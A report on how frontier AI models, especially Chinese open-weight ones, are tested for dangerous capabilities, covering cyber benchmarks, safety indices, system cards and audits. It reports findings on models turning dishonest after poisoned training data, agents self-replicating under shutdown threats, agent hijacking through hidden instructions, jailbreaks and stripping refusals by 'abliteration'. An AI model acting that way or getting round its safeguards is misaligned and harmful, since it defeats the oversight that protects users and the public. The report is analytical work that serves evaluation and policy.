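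The study also found a gradual decline in newer models' safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion.

### The second study

In February 2026 the laboratory published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of 13 models available by the end of January. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, and none was from DeepSeek. The five American models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

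The update covered five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical weapons. It therefore has no new results for the newer Chinese models in biology, the area where the laboratory's first study was least able to rule out serious danger.

To test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the researchers used puzzles from Cybench and their own benchmark, PACEbench, which they expanded by 17 scenarios to 32. PACEbench includes networks with several computers, attacks that combine flaws, and working defences. In an earlier trial, seven models solved some tasks with a single flaw but did much worse on larger networks, and none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall.

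On the Cybench puzzles, Liu and colleagues found that models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. The models also rarely recovered from mistakes. Two months later, Mythos Preview solved every Cybench puzzle that Anthropic gave it. The limits found in the Shanghai study were therefore specific to the models and agent software tested, and were a poor guide to what later models could do.

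Several of the other experiments examined how unsafe behaviour develops:

- **Deception:** Adding 1–5% of misaligned examples to a model's training data was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated areas. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only slightly.
- **Persuasion:** The researchers measured how far one model could change another's opinion. A new training method reduced the shift by up to 62.36% without weakening the model's general abilities.
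- **AI research:** Agents sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts as they added to their own memory and tools. Safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection.
- **Self-replication:** A new scenario gave agents limited resources and repeatedly threatened to shut them down, to see whether they would copy themselves to survive.

The update's overview marks which tests are new or revised, instead of giving a zone for nearly every test as the first study's overview did, so the update can't be read as a second finding that no model had crossed a red line. It tests ways of reducing the risks more extensively than the first study did, which may help developers more than another set of zone labels would.

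### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI uses its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025, to track changes over time in models from 15 Chinese and Western developers. The platform covers risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, Concordia AI gives every model a capability score, based on tests of dangerous skills, and a safety score, based on tests such as whether the model refuses harmful requests. It combines the two scores into a risk index that rises with capability and falls with safety.

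A simplified formula shows how such an index works, although Concordia AI's own calculation may differ:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety. Its risk is 80 × 10 / 100, or 8. Model B scores 50 for capability and 60 for safety, so its risk is 50 × 40 / 100, or 20, and it looks more than twice as dangerous. If someone removes both models' safeguards, their safety scores fall to zero and the risks become 80 for model A and 50 for model B, making model A the more dangerous one.

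An index of this kind therefore suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. For open-weight models, the capability score alone is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do. The low risk of the GPT and Claude families in Concordia AI's first report reflects both strong safeguards and their developers' control over access.

That report found that the highest risk index recorded had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Safer later models do not lower this record, so the figures describe the riskiest models rather than the average one. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had become riskier and then safer in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models had risen steeply. Reasoning models were much more capable than others but no safer. Open-weight models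 had safety scores similar to those of closed models, except in biology, where they scored notably lower.

By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increase is consistent with the rapid gains in other cyber tests that year, but its size is harder to interpret. Changes to the platform may have contributed to it, and an index several times as high doesn't mean a catastrophe is several times as likely.

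### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In Chinese, it is called a research network. It brings together experts from existing institutions and gives foreign governments and researchers a Chinese body to talk to.

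The association has no known programme for testing companies' models before release, and it does not approve releases. The internet regulator approves public services, and most of the published Chinese research on extreme risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. If the association's members test unreleased models for the government, they have not said so publicly. It is therefore a weak substitute for UK AISI or CAISI, though it could become a useful partner for joint tests.

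### Why so little is public

China's rules explain part of the gap. Companies must test their chatbots' answers before launch, so they have a strong reason to spend their safety budgets on content. CAICT has observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. But the rules can't explain why DeepSeek tested for self-replication and didn't publish the results.

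Competition over open weights explains that better. A company that reports a dangerous ability and then releases the model's weights invites calls for restrictions. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought Chinese regulation might soon change as open models approached the frontier. The export rules proposed in October made the risk to companies more concrete. But competition can also encourage disclosure. Z.ai used its cyber scores to promote GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders. Companies therefore have more reason to publish high capability scores than evidence that their safeguards fail.

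Smaller safety teams may also be part of the reason. Good biological trials are slow and costly, and Z.ai relied on outside teams even for software testing. This explanation is plausible but hard to assess, because little public evidence exists on how many people work on extreme risks at Chinese companies. It applies better to expensive trials than to cyber benchmarks, which Chinese developers already run.

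The capability lag is the explanation that best fits the timing. In 2025, a Chinese developer could argue that its models added little danger because stronger ones already existed, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had found no model above its yellow line for cyberattack. Z.ai and Moonshot explained their precautions in 2026, when their models were approaching American models in capability. A lag is a reason to expect less danger, but developers need tests to know how large it is, and it gives them no reason to withhold reassuring results.

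Some companies may privately report dangerous-capability results to officials. They already send the internet regulator their content tests, and Z.ai's partners reported software flaws to national databases. Such private reporting could leave no public trace, and there are good reasons to keep some details secret, but there is no public evidence that it is routine.

Z.ai and Moonshot clearly test their models for cyberattack capabilities and have published some of the results. DeepSeek has probably tested for more risks than it has reported. There is too little evidence to say what Alibaba and ByteDance test for. Z.ai had shared more about its risk assessments by December 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found that companies' disclosures did not adequately address key risks. Biology is the largest gap in what all five Chinese companies disclose. A developer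 could narrow this gap without revealing anything useful to an attacker by listing which biological tests it ran, on which version of the model, and whether refusals were switched off.

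## Outside tests of Chinese open-weight models

Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, foreign governments can test the model without asking the developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not test the versions that Z.ai and DeepSeek host, and it warns that those might give different results, especially on safeguards.

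Developers can't refuse this kind of testing, rush it or edit the findings. But testers can't count on the developer's engineers to tell them which prompts and tools work best, so they rely on the developer's recommended settings.

### DeepSeek's models

In the first of these evaluations, in 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

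In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyberattack, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old.

Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on every science and mathematics benchmark. But on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%, and on a set of hacking puzzles it scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's puzzle score from a sample. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well, but it could have picked a set that suited American models. CAISI's estimate is still probably the better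 guide to unfamiliar work, because DeepSeek chose which results to publish and could not have trained on PortBench.

### GLM-5.2 in detail

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The capability results, in per cent, include these:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
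|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The ExploitBench figures include credit for partial success. On CAISI's combined scales, GLM-5.2 was about as capable in cyber as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

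GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests that CAISI gave it, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI ran it on ten exploit-development tasks from ExploitBench, which had no overtly malicious framing and lasted up to 300 turns each. The second result matters more because an attacker can easily leave out the purpose of a request. A weaker model that never refuses may also be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that blocks the work.

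GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded willingness and detail, not accuracy, so a wrong answer counted as much as an equally detailed correct one. The result shows weaker refusals, but not that GLM-5.2 would help a novice make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a calendar event. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks on one task. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

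### Kimi K3, before the weights were out

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The two agencies ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the gap, but the agencies did not test this.

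On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

In its own assessment, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The agencies did not explain the rise to 24%. The rise is small compared with the American lead, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of two or three points between models.

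### How far behind?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattack by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI measured the lag by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases.

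On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. That age gap is the upper end of AISI's range.

V4 Pro fits the estimated range less well. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier among closed models. The estimate therefore describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general. AISI also treats its cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges.

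The true lag may be shorter, since AISI did not look for the prompts and tools that best suited each open-weight model, and says it probably underestimated these models slightly. AISI's estimate applies only to cyberattack, while CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro covers five areas, so the two agencies do not necessarily disagree.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can reliably complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

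Open-weight models make up for some of this by being cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, but Kimi K3's result shows that a model with a modest average can succeed on some runs.

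### How long defenders have

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair flaws before models of similar ability become available without safeguards. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would soon repeat those jumps.

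AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Moonshot's October model performs about as well as one that Anthropic released in June. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out, and AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held".

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small corporate network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither solved Zero Energy, which both of OpenAI's Astra models had solved. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two with about 3% to 56%.

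Doing Life is better protected than The Last Ones. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). Doing Life still has no human defenders, and AISI said the results did not necessarily show that either model could break into a well-defended network.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had cut hacking data from the model's training. Still, anyone can now download the model, and it performs about as well on these ranges as one that Anthropic gives only to vetted users.

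The organisations that received Mythos Preview in April therefore had a head start of roughly seven months. Most others had less, because they had to wait for someone else to find a flaw and publish a fix before they could install it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. If it is right, open-weight models will then be able to solve Zero Energy.

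### Safeguards that users can remove

Refusal training is the only one of a hosted model's safeguards that comes with downloaded weights, and users can remove it, for example through a technique called "abliteration". CAISI did not do this to GLM-5.2, so the safeguard scores it reports show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts. CAISI therefore calls the scores a lower bound.

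A good refusal score is therefore weak reassurance about an open-weight model, because it measures how the model behaves before anyone tries to change it. A bad score is more informative, because it means an attacker doesn't need to change the model. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's short cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 also refused none of its cyberattack or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

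Resistance to hijacking is different because the person running the agent is the victim and has no reason to remove the protection. GLM-5.2's good result on this test is therefore useful to businesses that run the model, although resistance to hijacking does nothing to stop a criminal from using it.

### Testing after the release

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after the model's weights were released. If it had found a catastrophic ability, nobody could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. Late testing can still help defenders learn what attackers can now do and help companies understand the models they already use. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

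Kimi K3's staged release gave the agencies a chance to report four days before the weights came out, but they could not delay the upload, and Moonshot published on schedule. The two-week delay that Axios reported for GLM-5.3 gave outside testers a similar chance. Outside tests could influence a Chinese release during such a period only if the developer chose to act on them.

### Are the comparisons fair?

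CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and administers export controls, so there is good reason to check its work for bias. Congress also has commercial aims. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment and recommends building an American alternative.

However, CAISI has published findings that don't help American companies. It reported that V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. Which result would serve American policy is also unclear, because a low cyber score makes American models look better but weakens the case for restricting Chinese ones. Shen, writing in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, presented Kimi K3's weak result as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI.

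Z.ai's own figures give some support to the agencies' numbers. Its model card for GLM-5.3 lists the same ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Shen reported from the joint assessment. Z.ai may have copied the scores instead of repeating the tests, but it was willing to publish them. UK AISI's involvement is a further check, although it relies on American access and so is not fully independent of Washington.

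The criticism that CAISI mixes security with politics is stronger for its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which listed censorship alongside security shortcomings as a possible risk to developers, consumers and American national security. Buyers may well want to know that a model censors its answers, but censorship is not evidence of whether the model can help with an attack. CAISI's 2026 assessments of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 did not measure censorship.

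When CAISI compared safeguards, it tested the American models with the external filters they have in public use, but the Chinese models with only their built-in refusals. CAISI chose this setup because it matches what people get when they run the weights themselves. The results are a fair comparison of the protection around each model in use, but a poor measure of how careful the companies are, because Z.ai may have filters on its hosted service that CAISI never tested.

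CAISI treated the models much more equally in its capability tests, which it ran with the American models' external filters off. Any remaining bias probably comes from using the same agent software and token limits for every model, which may not suit them all equally well. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a private evaluation of self-hosted weights, found that the model showed strong technical skill in areas such as reverse engineering and building exploits, even in some challenges it did not complete.

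Chinese officials do not appear to have answered these assessments directly. The state news agency Xinhua has instead emphasised the benefits of open weights. A week after the Kimi K3 results, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Yan, 2026) described such models as a way to close a global "intelligence gap" by giving poorer countries affordable tools. AISI also acknowledges benefits, including private hosting and safety research that requires access to the weights.

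Chinese institutes could check much of the evidence themselves, because ExploitBench and the Chinese models' weights are public and CAISI has published its main settings. To repeat the tests of the closed American models used for comparison, they would need versions with the filters switched off, which only the American developers can provide.

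## What developers publish about their tests

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's tests comes from its system cards. The developer writes the card, decides most of what goes into it and usually publishes it with the model. State laws in America require summaries of some of the contents but leave the detail to the company. Cards and risk reports are now so frequent that *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an online review of one Anthropic card, concentrates on what has changed since earlier ones. Even a very long card can leave out a fact readers need to judge whether the model is safe.

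### Checking a safety claim

To check a developer's claim that its model can't give a novice meaningful help with a weapon, a reader needs to know which version the developer tested, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, and what the test involved. The reader also needs to know the baseline, the scores and their uncertainty, the threshold, and how the developer got from the scores to its decision. Finally, it matters who else tested the model and whether they were free to publish what they found.

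Small errors in these details can mislead readers. Two days after publishing its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", which has different safeguards. It also corrected the reasoning setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test, from maximum to high.

Letting a model reason for longer doesn't always improve its test results. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected details of companies' tests for the July 2026 edition of its safety index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests in Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode, than without it. The Deep Think result alone would therefore have understated the model's ability.

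The institute's evidence on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows why baselines and sample sizes matter. OpenAI used TroubleshootingBench, which had three questions on each of 52 procedures from scientists' own laboratory work. Twelve scientists with PhDs set the baseline, and the 80th-percentile score among them was 36.4%. Only two or three of them can have scored higher, so the "expert" score would shift if OpenAI had recruited a slightly different group.

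Another of GPT-5.5's biology tests had 108 questions. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 50% on 108 questions has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on questions of this kind could be anywhere from 41% to 59%. A company that reports only "50%" makes the result look more precise than it is.

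Readers also need to know how closely a test resembles the model's training, because a good result on familiar material is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and how training related to its honeypot test, in which a model gets a tempting chance to misbehave. It also expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. These additions were useful, but some organisations already had the model. The Next Web reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), that a limited set of organisations had access and that subscribers would get it within days.

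Outside testers are rarely free to publish everything they find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers can publish findings about the released model but need its approval to publish pre-release results. OpenAI also has the final say on what goes into its system cards, as Google does for its model cards. Anthropic lets testers publish after a company review, which may lead to redactions. Readers therefore can't be sure that a card includes all the problems outside testers found.

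### What developers should keep secret

Developers are right to withhold the questions and answers of a weapons test, working exploits for unfixed flaws, and jailbreaks that still work. Detailed marking criteria can be just as dangerous, because they may list what a successful plan must contain. Developers can also keep harmless test questions private so that the questions don't end up in training data.

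A company can still publish how many questions it asked, what kind of expert wrote them, which version it tested, the settings, the baseline, the score and the threshold. The Future of Life Institute warns that companies may cite hazards to limit transparency, especially in biology. Trade secrets are a separate reason to withhold information. Anthropic had a legitimate commercial interest in redacting METR's assessment of the company's AI research, but keeping such material from the public is easier to justify than keeping it from an independent expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

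### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents, news reports and answers to its own survey up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Seven independent experts then graded the companies against fixed standards, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and some did not grade every area.

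Risk assessment is the area closest to pre-release testing. Its six indicators cover dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. On the institute's scale, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

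Even the leaders had large gaps. No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined, though Anthropic had run one on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. None had commissioned an independent review of its own evaluations. OpenAI, which received a C+, had outside tests that finished only after staff were using the model widely, while those of Meta, which received a D+, finished before broad internal use.

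The table uses the index's evidence and adds later information about Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which the index did not cover. An asterisk marks a row that describes only what the institute had found by 3 June. Google and Alibaba, at least, have newer models.

| Developer and model | Version and elicitation | Dangerous abilities and behaviour tested | Threshold and decision | Outside testers | Index grade |
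|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 (September and November 2026) | Mostly the final checkpoint, plus a helpful-only version (5.1) | Biology, chemistry, cyber, AI research, misaligned behaviour | Below the threshold for novel weapons | METR and others | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (April and September 2026) | Launch version, plus versions with fewer refusals (GPT-5.5) | Biology, chemistry, cyber, AI research, deception | High in biology and cyber (GPT-5.5); Critical in cyber (Astra), released with safeguards | CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular and others (GPT-5.5) | C+ |
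| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro* | Google changed the model after the final tests and described the changes | Biology, chemistry, cyber, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Reached the alert threshold in cyber, but no critical level | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark* | Released version, plus a helpful-only version | Biology, chemistry, cyber, loss of control | High risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | D+ |
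| xAI, Grok 4.1* | Safeguards off for ability tests | Biology, chemistry, cyber, deception | No risk level given | Not specified | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Maximum reasoning, with detailed settings | Cyber | Two-week delay for the weights; no threshold given | Vetted security partners | F (for GLM-5) |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Comparison with a similar version that kept its cyber training data | Cyber | A general aim not to extend the cyber frontier | UK AISI, with results after release | Not graded |
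| DeepSeek, V4 and its December 2026 policy | Policy requires tests without the hosted service's filters | None mentioned for V4 | Policy sets three tiers for publishing weights | None mentioned for V4 | F |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None mentioned | F |
| Mistral, Large 3* | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None mentioned | F |

Z.ai's entry has changed the most. When the institute collected its evidence, the only relevant result it found for GLM-5 was a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which Z.ai had presented as a sign of the model's skill rather than as part of a risk assessment. Z.ai also told the institute that it had not commissioned any outside testing before release. Its card for GLM-5.3 includes detailed cyber results, which would probably have earned Z.ai a better grade for elicitation, but nothing comparable on biology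 or loss of control.

### China and the West

A company's location is a poor guide to how much it discloses. All three Chinese companies in the index failed on risk assessment, and the four best grades went to American companies, but Mistral, which is French, also failed, and xAI did only slightly better. Across all six areas, Z.ai and Alibaba scored 0.88 and 0.87 on a scale where an A is 4, ahead of xAI at 0.65 and DeepSeek at 0.47. Mistral came last with 0.33, although the EU has some of the strictest AI rules.

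The Future of Life Institute cautions that comparing Chinese and American companies fairly is hard. Voluntary commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies often look to draft laws and government standards for guidance, and it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary commitments or to follow such drafts and standards. The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer public promises partly because their government expects different things of them. To help the graders allow for this, it gave them a summary of Chinese rules for each area.

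This caution matters less for risk assessment than for other areas. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed frontier risks, so compliance with Chinese law can't substitute for published evidence about them. The grades describe that evidence fairly, but they are less fair as a judgement of how responsibly each company responded to its own government.

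A stronger objection is that the index grades disclosure more than testing. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they publish. DeepSeek, for example, could not have earned credit for its unpublished tests. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true, so a company that describes its tests well has an advantage over one that tests just as carefully in private.

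This makes the grades a poor estimate of how dangerous each company's models are, but they still help anyone deciding whose safety claims to rely on, because a hospital or a foreign government can't base a decision on tests it has never seen. Small differences in grade mean little. The institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same C+.

### What a Swiss open-weight project publishes

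An open-weight developer can publish tests before release without a large commercial safety team. Apertus is a family of open models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Staff manually reviewed every candidate for release, and a single risk that was both likely and severe could block a candidate.

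The team assumed that users would remove the models' refusals, so it removed them itself and tested the altered copies alongside the originals. It also gave the altered copies to outside testers. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested for cyberattack ability, the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk, and Spiez Laboratory, a federal body, covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

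The altered models gave realistic-looking instructions for such weapons, but Xu and colleagues found that none was sufficient on its own or added to what was already on the web. Orange found the models of limited use for attacks and much less useful than other common open-weight models. The 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used human-written jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the models' limited abilities as the main defence against misuse.

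They withhold the manual test criteria because these could help an attacker, but offer the review report on request. They also publish a table showing which risks they evaluated fully, partly or not at all. Such gaps are harder to find in most commercial model cards.

Some of the evidence is thin. The appendix on the manual tests gives conclusions without scores or numerical thresholds, and doesn't set out the two government bodies' findings separately. The team's own threat model is an attacker working at home, which excludes biological and nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues argue that such tests matter more for frontier models than for a medium-sized one like theirs. That is reasonable, but the Apertus team also had an easier case to make than DeepSeek or Z.ai would, because the developer of a weak model has little bad news to publish and a public research project has no competitors to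 worry about.

### What independent audits would add

Outside testers usually examine a model, while an auditor would also examine the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential records to verify developers' safety claims. The experts would also compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They could check that the company released the version it tested, read the test questions it can't publish, and find out whether it left out bad results. An audit would also cover models the company uses only internally.

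Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level requires more confidential information and a wider look at the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the best current practice reached only the lowest level and that the top two were not yet feasible.

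One obstacle is that outside testers can often only send a model prompts and read its outputs, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Deeper access would let them see some of the model's internal activity, or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. The deepest access would let them retrain the model, which can reveal abilities that prompting misses. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels.

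Companies have good reasons to be careful about access, because a model's word probabilities alone can reveal details of its design, and a leaked helpful-only version could do real harm. Testers can reduce some of these risks by using a restricted connection or working on the company's premises. Giving testers more time is easier. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. By June 2026, OpenAI and Google were reporting that their longest periods of outside access had lasted two to three weeks.

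METR's October 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic went further than any of the outside reviews in the index, and came close to the second level of assurance for one kind of risk. More companies will soon have auditors under the White House accord and, from 2028, Illinois law.

Companies would normally pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want rules that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea, though these rules would also constrain their employers.

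Audits can also go out of date quickly. A developer may change a hosted model or its filters within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with its assumptions and to expire when they no longer hold. Published weights don't change, so an audit of an open-weight model's abilities should stay valid longer, though better ways of eliciting those abilities could still overturn its findings.
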